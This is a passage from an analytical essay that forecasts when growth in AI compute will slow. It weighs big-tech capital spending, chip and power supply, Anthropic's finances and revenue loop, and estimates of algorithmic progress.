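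So far, spending has not slowed in the way predicted in 2025. OpenAI planned to triple its spending in 2026, faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the calculation behind that prediction, and investors have lent large sums before seeing what the previous round earned. The argument that investors will be cautious may still hold for the next tenfold increase, which would require new chip factories.

### Dating it by the compute left to take over

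The leading developers have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, partly by using a growing share of the world's chips. They cannot keep doing this once they use most of those chips. In May 2026, Josh You estimated how much further their share could grow.

He estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million, but some were not yet installed. If installation took three months, about 16 million were running, and if it took six months, about 12 million were. The three companies therefore used about 20–30% of the world's working AI compute. With Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab included, the share was probably less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, openly available models, and other uses such as choosing what people see on social media.

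As an illustration, Josh You supposed that the two largest users have 20% of world compute, and that their compute quadruples every year while world compute triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 a year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five.

The result depends heavily on all three numbers. Epoch AI's later estimates put the five largest developers together at about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of 16 million. World compute may also grow by 2.7× in 2026 rather than 3×, as in the example of sales and stock above. The next table shows when each group would reach 80% if its compute quadrupled every year.

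| Group, with its share at the end of 2025 | World compute grows 3× a year | World compute grows 2.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 20% | late 2030 | mid-2029 |
| Five largest developers, 38% | mid-2028 | late 2027 |

The dates for five developers assume that Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are growing as fast as OpenAI did, but nobody outside those companies knows whether they are. An 80% share may also be too high a limit, since Google and Meta earn most of their money from products that need many of the same chips. A developer can also grow by using another developer's chips, which doesn't change the group's share. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older data centre, and part of Colossus 2.

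If AI developers could no longer increase their share of world compute, their compute would grow only about as fast as the world total, at roughly 2.5× a year instead of 4×. To keep it growing at 4×, the world would have to increase its spending on AI chips and data centres about 2.7-fold every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $7 trillion in 2029, more than 6% of world output.

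### Money

Whether world compute can keep growing 2.5-fold a year depends first on the companies that buy most of the chips. Epoch AI calculated from their financial filings that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year since 2023, while the cash from their operations has grown about 23% a year. If both trends continue, capital spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026.

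*Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reported at the end of October that the five companies were spending more than their operations brought in. Meta reached that point a year earlier than the trend implied. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, turned negative in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). Meta's shares fell 7% on the day of that report. The company still had over $82 billion in cash and securities. All five companies remain profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over the years in which it is used.

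From this point, spending can grow 70% a year only if outside investors supply more money each year. Suppose that spending and operating cash are both $700 billion in 2026, and that spending keeps growing 70% a year while operating cash grows 23%. The companies would then spend about $1.2 trillion in 2027 and need $330 billion from outside investors. In 2028 they would spend $2 trillion and need about $960 billion. If they instead spent only their operating cash, spending would grow 23% a year, and the compute of the chips they buy would grow about 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

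Financial analysts expect something in between. Figures compiled by Reuters put spending at about $730 billion in 2026, and the rise between 2025 and 2027 at $534 billion (The Next Web, 2026). If spending in 2026 is 70% higher than in 2025, then it was about $430 billion in 2025 and will be about $960 billion in 2027, only a third more than in 2026. This estimate is rough because the figures may not all cover the same companies. Analysts' forecasts have also been far too low before. In January they expected $485 billion for 2026, and by July they had raised that by half.

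People in the industry disagree about whether money is already the main limit. The Information describes capital, not compute, as the primary bottleneck. Building enough data centres to meet one projection of demand for 2030 could cost nearly $7 trillion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the funding of Anthropic's data centres and concludes that money is not the main limit in the near term. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Within months, investors had agreed to lend nearly $50 billion.

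Most of the loans are backed by other companies. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest, while the other $4.5 billion, which Broadcom doesn't back, pays 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google backs part of the rent.

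This is good evidence that lenders will pay for compute before its user has the revenue to pay for it. It is weaker evidence of how much they will lend in total. Broadcom and Google profit from selling the chips whose financing they support, so a fall in demand for AI would weaken both the borrower and its guarantors. Broadcom and the lenders want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. At that rate, 20 gigawatts would cost about $760 billion, roughly fifteen times what investors have lent for Anthropic's plan.

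### Power, memory and chip factories

However much buyers spend, they cannot get compute faster than suppliers can deliver it. Electric power at the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a growth rate of about 2.3-fold a year. Computing power at the largest site has grown faster, at 3.3-fold a year, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Large US power plants have taken two to six years to build. For Anthropic's project, five developers who already had land, permits and grid connections built at the same time, so a power shortage at any one place did not delay the whole project. Power is therefore more likely to limit the largest site than the world's total compute.

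Chips are harder to work around. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory placed next to the processor) and a factory that joins the two in one package. Epoch AI found that memory and packaging, rather than processors, limited the output of AI chips in 2025. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. If it gets more expensive, a dollar will buy less compute than it otherwise would. If price-performance improves by only 30% a year, which Josh You gives as the historical rate, instead of 49%, spending growth of 70% will produce 2.2-fold growth in compute instead of 2.5-fold.

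To make more processors, a manufacturer can add equipment to an existing factory, which takes about two years, or build a new one, which takes four or five. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, will spend up to $56 billion on capacity in 2026, and its customers are asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* Much of what it orders now won't produce chips until 2028. So if developers decide in 2027 that they want compute to grow faster, they can't expect many additional chips before 2029.

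The supply of one kind of chip can still jump. The total computing power of the Google chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Factories can move capacity from one customer to another, so total sales are a better guide for a forecaster than one supplier's figures.

The rise in rental prices in 2026 could reflect a shortage of chips or a shortage of money to build data centres. Chips going unsold because nobody can pay for them would be a clearer sign of a shortage of money, but there has been no sign of this. In 2027, chip supply looks likely to limit growth more than money does. In 2028, when the companies would need close to a trillion dollars in outside funding, money is at least as likely to run short as chips.

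### Ways around the limits

The simplest reply to the lead-time argument is that companies are learning to build faster. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days. Edelman and Ho expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects most of Hyperion's planned compute by January 2028, about three years after work began. Sites take an average of 2.1 years to reach a gigawatt, though Epoch AI counts from the first visible clearing of land, which leaves out the time spent on permits, contracts and finance. Faster data center construction also doesn't shorten the lead times for chip factories, which are the longest in the table.

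Developers could also give a larger share of their chips to the final training run, which produces the released model. In 2024, final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute. If its research compute grew 2.5-fold a year while its largest run grew fivefold, the run's share would double every year, from 10% to 80% in three years. Edelman and Ho were more cautious and thought this could keep training runs on trend for another year or two. Developers can't repeat this increase once most of their research compute goes to the final run, and they need the same chips to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models is growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand may be growing tenfold.

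A limit on the length of training runs could slow growth, though. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make no economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. If the trend continues, runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. If nothing else changes, growth in the compute used for the largest runs would then fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Developers could make up for this by using more chips at once.

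Government money could raise the limit on spending. The US already invests 1.4% of its output in computing infrastructure. Adding another 1%, the Manhattan Project's share, would raise the total by about 70%, which is one more year of growth at the recent pace. A government might do more by shortening the wait for permits, power and factories.

The last possibility is that AI makes the economy grow much faster. Only this could keep compute growing at the old rate for a long time. For spending on compute to rise 70% a year without taking a larger share of output, output would also have to rise 70% a year. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimates that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US growth in the first three quarters of 2025. But that figure counts the money spent on building data centres, so it isn't evidence that AI has made the rest of the economy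 more productive.

### When growth is likely to slow

The three methods give dates between 2027 and the early 2030s, and they apply to different kinds of compute. The ranges below are judgements that also consider the evidence on money and supply.

| Compute | Recent growth per year | Likely growth after the slowdown | Likely start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold worldwide | 2.5× | 1.8–2× | 2027–2029 |
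| All compute used by the leading developers | about 4× | 2–2.5× | 2028–2030 |
| Largest training runs | 5×, uncertain since 2025 | about 3.5×, later 2–2.5× | 2027 or already begun; later fall in 2029–2031 |

A forecaster who needs a single date for when growth in the leading developers' total compute will slow could use 2029, with about an 80% chance that growth falls below 2.5× a year between 2027 and 2032. The slowdown would come as early as 2027 only if investors lost patience soon, and as late as 2032 only if lenders supplied trillions of dollars or AI had begun to speed up the economy.

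The most useful sign will come early in 2027, when the large cloud companies announce their budgets for the year. Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that four of them will spend over $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier. Another rise of 70% would take them past $1.2 trillion and make a slowdown before 2029 less likely. A rise of 25% would mean that growth in chip sales is already falling below 2×, and the central date should then move to 2028. In October, Meta declined to say what it would spend in 2027 but said it would keep investing aggressively.

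Interest rates on AI debt will show whether lenders are becoming more careful, especially on loans that no supplier guarantees. If lenders stop making such loans at around 8.5%, outside money will probably not cover the funding gap in 2028.

Sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips will help show whether growth in chip sales is really slowing. If total sales are still growing less than 2.5-fold a year after several quarters of Rubin deliveries, a lull between chip generations can no longer explain the slowdown. We will also learn in late 2027 whether Hyperion and a similar site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, open on time. If both open a year late, the record for a single site would grow only about 1.5-fold a year from mid-2026 to the end of 2028.

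The best evidence on training runs would be a reliable estimate of the compute used to train any leading model released in 2026. A figure near 5 × 10^27 FLOP would mean that the trend of fivefold annual growth had continued. If the largest run used only about 10^27 FLOP, training compute would have grown less than twofold a year since Grok 4, and the slowdown would already have started.

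## Judging whether commercial interest will speed progress up

Compute growth will probably slow around 2029 unless spending on it keeps growing. People who expect commercial interest to speed AI up think spending will keep growing, because better models earn more money, which pays for better models. This argument has far more evidence than it had in 2018. As late as 2022, OpenAI's revenue was only $28 million.

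### Two claims in one argument

The argument treats spending on AI both as evidence and as a cause, and either claim can be true without the other.

The spending on AI is evidence that informed people expect large returns. Big investors can study a company's accounts, talk to its customers and ask about its plans, and they lose their own money if they are wrong. A forecaster who knows less has some reason to move towards their view.

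Investment speeds up AI progress by paying for chips and researchers, however much or little investors know about AI. It also makes it worthwhile to design chips specially for AI, as Google and Amazon have done, and to build factories for them. Competition adds pressure to move quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic filed a document to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from it, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of its research.

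The strongest version of the argument is that each generation of models raises the budget for the next. If so, the projected dates when developers run out of money are too early, because they are based on a spending limit that stays fixed as models improve.

### What investors' spending is evidence of

Anthropic raised $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly seven times its revenue of $16.3 billion, according to *AI*, a newsletter post about the same filing (Parekh, 2026). In May, the company announced $65 billion of new funding in a deal that valued it at $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

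These investors expect profits, but a company can profit without much better models by selling the ones it already has to more customers. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) says that AI revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow. A high valuation is therefore good evidence that many people will use AI, but weaker evidence that AI will improve quickly.

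Investors can also be wrong together, because they read the same reports and fear missing the same opportunity. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who judged independently. Computing investors have made this mistake before. Epoch AI describes how spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of economic output in 2000, then fell after the dot-com crash. Over the next 25 years, the computing industry shrank relative to the rest of the economy.

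The best reply is that AI companies now have paying customers as well as investors. By September 2026, more than 1,900 customers had each paid Anthropic at least $1 million in the previous year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Customers can try a product before they spend more on it, so their spending is better evidence that AI is useful than investors' money is.

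Even so, some customers may be experimenting. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that the consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic still has to pay for the compute it has ordered.

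Most of these objections don't undermine the claim that commercial interest speeds up progress. Chips work just as well if the investors who paid for them lose money. If investors were all making the same mistake, progress would slow only once they noticed and stopped investing.

### How quickly money becomes better models

You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue buys more compute, and compute produces better AI. Some steps are much faster than others.

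**Better models take months to turn into revenue.** Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little help, became much more useful in late 2025. Anthropic's revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and had reached $81 billion by 31 October. The table shows how long the run rate took to double in each period.

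| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic combined |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3 months | 7 months |
| 2025 | 4 months | 5 months |
| January–March 2026 | 2 months | 3 months |
| April–July 2026 | 4 months | 4 months |
| August–October 2026 | 9 months | no figure |

The combined figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence about demand for AI, because some of Anthropic's growth came from customers it won from OpenAI. They rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, a pace equivalent to 7.5-fold growth in a year. They grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and 3.1-fold in 2024. The totals are rough because the two companies count sales through cloud platforms differently.

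Anthropic's growth then slowed sharply. Mowshowitz blames a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's, and expects growth to pick up again. You and Bye suggest that revenue may instead grow quickly when models pass a threshold of usefulness, then more slowly. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after it launched ChatGPT, but only threefold in 2024. If so, a forecaster shouldn't assume the growth of early 2026 will continue unless there is a reason to expect another threshold soon.

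The link from revenue to compute is slower and weaker. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew almost 15-fold, but its spending on compute grew only fourfold, about as fast as it had since 2023. Its compute spending per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 in early 2025 to 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's compute spending then jumped to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or almost 60 cents per dollar of revenue. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company returned to an operating loss. So the company did spend the extra revenue on compute after a quarter or two, though some of it may have covered higher prices instead of more chips.

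Anthropic could have spent more, since at the end of June it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough for more than three years of compute at the third-quarter rate. This suggests that money was not the main thing holding it back. More money cannot remove the wait for chip factories and power, and sometimes it cannot get a data centre built at all. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, according to a count cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

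A company with money can avoid the wait by renting chips that are already running, as Anthropic did with SpaceXAI's Colossus 1. But this moves compute from one developer to another, so it speeds up overall AI progress only if the new user does more with the chips than the old one would have.

Investors also commit in stages. Anthropic completed one funding round in February 2026 and the next in May, after investors had seen its revenue surge. The company has agreed to purchases and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute, but only $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months from September 2026, and about half falls due after 2030, so the total is a poor guide to how much compute Anthropic will have in 2027. But some of the contracts require payment even for capacity that Anthropic doesn't use, so if demand fell, its spending would fall more slowly.

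Turning compute and staff into better models is the slowest step because new compute has long lead times. Hiring has limits too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. High pay can attract people from other fields, but some of that money only moves researchers between AI companies, as when Meta made very large offers to top researchers in 2025.

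Competition gives every developer a reason to buy more compute, but it also pushes down the prices they can charge. Parekh expects OpenAI to undercut Anthropic now that Anthropic's profit margins are public, which would leave both companies with less to spend.

### When the loop would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong such a loop has to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without help from outside. Put simply, a gain in capability must bring in enough money to buy a larger gain next time. Their condition has five new elasticities, but it can be shortened to:

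G + b × (c + r) > 1

- G is the strength of the separate loop in which AI systems do AI research.
- b is the percentage rise in money when capability rises by 1%.
- c is the percentage rise in capability from 1% more training compute and 1% more data.
- r is the percentage rise in capability from 1% more compute for research, through the better algorithms it produces.

The dividing line is 1, as a simplified case shows. If G and r are left out and compute grows only with the money the loop brings in, compute grows at a constant rate when b × c is 1. When b × c is 0.5, the growth rate halves every time compute quadruples. When it is 1.2, the growth rate rises by about a third every time compute quadruples. A loop with b × c below 1 still adds to progress, but growth fades unless something else supports it, such as cheaper chips or new investors.

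Cunningham and colleagues have a usable estimate for only one of the five elasticities, the effect of training compute on capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. There is almost no data for estimating three of the others: the effect of data on capability, and the effects of experimental compute and inference compute on algorithmic progress.

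The fifth is b, the link from capability to money, which the commercial-interest argument depends on most. If "money" means the output of the whole economy, there is little evidence so far that AI has raised it. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. If "money" means a developer's budget, most of it comes from investors, and nobody has measured how much more they provide when models improve. Cunningham and colleagues calculate a value only for the research loop, both for these reasons and because they expect the economic loop to be slower.

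We can use Anthropic's accounts to roughly check the simplest version, which includes only training compute. Anthropic's models gained 16 points on the index between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. By the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use, about 12 times as much training compute would produce a 16-point gain by itself. The loop therefore reaches 1 if a 16-point gain brings in about 12 times as much money for compute.

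Over roughly the same period, from the first quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 31-fold and its spending on compute rose sixfold. The loop looks strong enough when measured by revenue, but not when measured by actual spending. Both figures probably overstate its strength, because the growth came not only from better models but also from more people learning about AI and customers switching from rivals. However, this check leaves out data and research compute, which would make the loop stronger. It can't settle whether the loop is above or below 1, but it shows that the answer depends on how much of the revenue is spent on compute.

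The condition assumes that 1% more money buys 1% more new compute. For a single company, it also assumes that buying more chips doesn't raise their price much. But Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause of the 30% rise in chip rental prices in early 2026. If a company's budget doubles while the price of chips rises 30%, it gets only about 1.5 times as much compute.

### Demand for more AI than the chips can supply

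Higher rents also support the commercial-interest argument, since they suggest that customers want more AI than the installed chips can deliver. Epoch AI measures demand and capacity in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, and puts growth at tenfold a year for demand and 3.4-fold for capacity. If both rates hold, demand roughly triples every year relative to capacity.

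At the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest chips could have produced about 6 billion tokens a second for typical coding agents if they all ran a model like Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model that anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The higher figure assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as Apple allows some of its engineers to. The surplus would last about 20 months if demand was 1 billion tokens a second, and less than five months if demand was 4 billion.

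These growth rates overstate the shortage, though. The tenfold figure counts tokens that companies delivered, not unmet demand. Usage could grow faster than capacity because companies moved to smaller models, ran them more efficiently or used chips that had been idle. Falling prices also encouraged people to use more. Epoch AI says it doesn't know which models produced the tokens, and a token from a small model needs far less compute than one from a large model.

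The rental prices are more convincing, because buyers pay more only when they can't easily find chips elsewhere. Anthropic has also lowered its customers' usage limits at busy times. Together, these are good evidence that customers would have bought more AI in early 2026 if more compute had been available. That unmet demand gives chipmakers a reason to expand, but new factories take years to build.

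### Whether better algorithms raise spending on compute

Epoch AI argued that better algorithms usually make developers spend more. Many people drew the opposite conclusion in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model cheaply. They expected commercial interest in chips to fall as algorithms improved, because developers could do the same work with fewer chips.

It gave two reasons. If a new method also works in very large training runs, each run produces a better model for the same money, which makes the run a better investment. Better methods also make work done by AI cheaper, so companies buy more of it where it can replace other things they pay for, such as human labour.

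Whether total spending rises depends on how much customer demand grows. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for a task. Total compute rises by half if customers ask for three times as many tasks, but falls by a quarter if they ask for only 1.5 times as many.

People often support the optimistic case with the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Epoch AI considers this weak support, because most studies of modern energy use find that efficiency reduces consumption. It relies instead on the history of AI, in which spending on compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithmic progress was cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year.

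That record rules out the claim that better algorithms always reduce spending, but it doesn't show that they caused the increase. Investors may have had other reasons to spend more, and spending might have risen even faster without the better algorithms. Cheaper computation also hasn't always increased computing's share of the economy, which grew before 2000 but not after, even though computation got cheaper in both periods.

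Epoch AI expects AI to avoid this pattern if it can do the work of employees. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and spending on computing hardware was about 0.6% when the essay appeared, so spending could grow a hundredfold. If AI stays a tool that each person needs only a limited amount of, better algorithms will eventually reduce spending. So far, the rise in revenue from coding agents fits the first case better, because companies are paying for AI to do work that they also pay engineers to do. But software is only one kind of work, and it may be unusually easy to automate.

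### Chips for customers or for research

Serving customers brings in revenue, but it uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on compute for customers, so research took about 60% of the total. At MiniMax and Z.ai, which had far less revenue, research took about 79% and 95%. The comparison covers only three companies, but it suggests that the research share falls as sales grow.

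If serving customers takes up a growing share of a developer's compute, its research compute grows more slowly than its total compute. Suppose total compute quadruples in a year while the research share falls from 60% to 40%. Research compute then grows only 2.7-fold, while compute for customers grows sixfold. A forecaster who assumed that research compute had also quadrupled would overestimate how many experiments the developer could run and how large a model training run it could carry out.

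The usual reply is that customers pay for more chips than they use. In 2025, serving customers cost Anthropic about 60 cents per dollar of revenue. The remaining $1.8 billion covered less than half the cost of research compute, and investors had to cover the rest. By the second quarter of 2026, all compute, including for research, cost only 48 cents per dollar of revenue, so customers were paying for research compute as well.

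This reply works when a developer can turn its profit into more chips. When chips are scarce, as they were in 2026, profit earned today may not buy research compute until much later, while customers need compute now. Anthropic's agents make this worse because they use more compute than its other products. But figures for a single year can't show whether serving customers has displaced any research. Showing that would require knowing how much compute Anthropic's researchers had each quarter, which the company doesn't publish.

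### Comparing commercial interest with the trend

Commercial interest, like compute growth, is a reason to raise a forecast only if it is growing faster than it did during the period the trend is based on. From 2023 to 2025, as time horizons lengthened, the leading developers' spending on compute grew three- to fourfold a year. Continued growth at that rate may help postpone the slowdown expected around 2029, but it is no reason to expect progress faster than the trend.

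Spending on compute is the best measure for this comparison. Revenue growth can be misleading because a company may save the extra money, use it to replace investors' money, or lose it to higher chip prices.

A forecaster who reads about Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments may wonder whether to expect faster progress. Anthropic spent roughly $21 billion on compute in the year to September 2026, including an estimated $2.5 billion for the last quarter of 2025. Its spending has been growing fourfold a year, so a forecast that extends this trend already includes about $84 billion for the following year. The commitments due in that year come to $70.7 billion, or 3.4 times the previous year's spending. If Anthropic spends only that, it will end the year about six weeks behind the trend.

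Anthropic could well buy more computing power than it has already agreed to. Suppose it spends $105 billion in a year, five times as much as the year before and 25% more than the trend of fourfold annual growth would give. On that trend, spending rises 25% in about two months, so Anthropic would be about two months ahead. Even a surge this large would have to last several years to change the forecast much, and some of the extra chips would otherwise have gone to other developers.

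For AI as a whole, the better comparison is capital spending by the largest cloud companies. If it rises by only a third in 2027, as analysts' figures imply, it will fall more than five months behind its trend of 70% a year. To get three months ahead of trend that year, spending would have to rise 94%, from about $730 billion in 2026 to $1.4 trillion in 2027.

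## Estimating how far better algorithms depend on more compute

If spending on compute falls behind its trend, how much AI progress slows will depend largely on how fast algorithms have been improving and whether that improvement slows too. Suppose training compute has been growing fivefold a year and then starts taking twice as long to double. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute doubles about 30% less often. If they keep improving tenfold a year, as some researchers believe they have been, it doubles only about 20% less often. If algorithmic progress also slows by half, effective compute doubles 50% less often in either case.

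Slower compute growth could slow progress in algorithms in two ways. Researchers would have less compute for finding and testing new methods, and developers would gain less from methods that work best in large training runs.

### How fast algorithms have improved

Most forecasts start from Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year. They fitted a scaling law to hundreds of language models and let the value of each parameter and each piece of training text rise at a steady yearly rate, which is their measure of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the total at about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the study's range as two- to sixfold a year, but a later calculation with updated data widened it to 1.5- to 64-fold.

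The method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. But the developers with the most compute may also have the best algorithms, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the study's lead author, cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Ho calls this argument potentially devastating.

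Whitfill and colleagues instead started from METR's time horizons. In the two model families they studied, 1% more training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45%. Horizons have grown about 3.3-fold a year, which at that elasticity requires roughly 14 times as much effective compute each year. If training compute grew about fourfold a year, better algorithms must have supplied the remaining factor of 3.5. If the elasticity were 0.6 instead of 0.45, algorithms would have improved only about 1.8-fold a year.

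Ho's own best guess is now tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. This informal judgement covers all of training, including post-training, the later stage when a model learns to follow instructions and reason through problems. Epoch AI has estimated that the first reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests as much as they would have with ten times more training compute.

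Several other estimates rest on narrower comparisons. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined scores from many tests into one scale of ability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracked the least compute any developer needed to reach each level of ability. In their September 2026 essay *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained small models using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* used records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible.

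| Estimate | What it compares | Algorithmic progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small models on easy tests, 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
| Gundlach | Small models of fixed size, 2019–2026 | 1.6×, or 2.2× with better data |
| Ho and colleagues | Prediction error, 2012–2023 | 2.8× (1.5–64×) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon, 2019–2025 | 3.5× (2–37×) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined test scores | 6× (2–50×) |
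| Epoch AI | Judgement about all of training | 10× (2–50×) |
| MIRI | Least compute to match an existing ability | 60× |

MIRI's figure is so high partly because it measures how fast developers catch up with abilities that already exist. Catching up can take little compute, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities using about 3% of the training compute. But someone first had to train the larger model, so the catch-up rate is a poor guide to how fast the most capable models improve.

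The low estimates come from small models, and they also differ in how they treat data. The speedrun keeps the training text fixed. With the text fixed, Gundlach finds a total gain of about 30-fold since 2019. Including better data and better use of it raises the gain to about 300-fold. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training time for the same kind of model fell 700-fold over those years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

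Patel and Han found that better data had cut the compute needed 12-fold in six years, while better model designs had cut it only 3.7-fold. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had already argued that data accounts for most of the progress, though it noted signs that new designs and training methods were starting to contribute more. The two gains overlap, so the combined improvement that Patel and Han measured was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give.

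There are also few models to compare, so a single pair can produce an absurd result. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 244-million-fold in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also got rates from twofold to 400-fold a year by comparing individual models directly, a method it describes as quite unreliable.

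Agreement between estimates can mislead too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that imply the compute needed halves every six to eight months. The first is by Ho and colleagues, and the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency improves fourfold a year. The third, about threefold a year, comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year and then removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. But the third estimate is based on the cost of running models, and developers can make a finished model cheaper to run without making the next one cheaper to train, so it does little to confirm the others.

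A forecaster who works with time horizons should assume that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, because that rate comes from the trend in time horizons. A tenfold rate, combined with fourfold compute growth and an elasticity of 0.45, implies that time horizons grew 5.3-fold a year, but they actually grew 3.3-fold.

### Compute for finding new methods

Final training runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI based this figure on press reports of what OpenAI had told investors and on its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI assumed was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for three to five and a half months. Experiments accounted for at most the other 90%, which also includes generating training text and training models that OpenAI never released.

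The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai gave Denain and Wu mixed evidence that companies behind the leaders need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax spent a larger share of its research compute on final runs than OpenAI did, but most of the difference disappears when its video models are excluded. Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

Although these shares show that developers consider experiments worth the money, they don't show how much running fewer would slow progress, because a company presumably runs its most promising experiments first.

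In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) measured how much compute was needed to develop 36 innovations used in training two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and recorded the computing power of the chips.

Many of the innovations needed little compute. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and ran on eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they produced the same mathematical result more efficiently and researchers could check them without a full training run, though some of these still needed many chips for testing. Half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with eight H100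 chips.

Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A slowdown in compute growth is much milder than the limits in the study, since developers would still have more compute every year. But the compute used per innovation was also rising about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that used almost none. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

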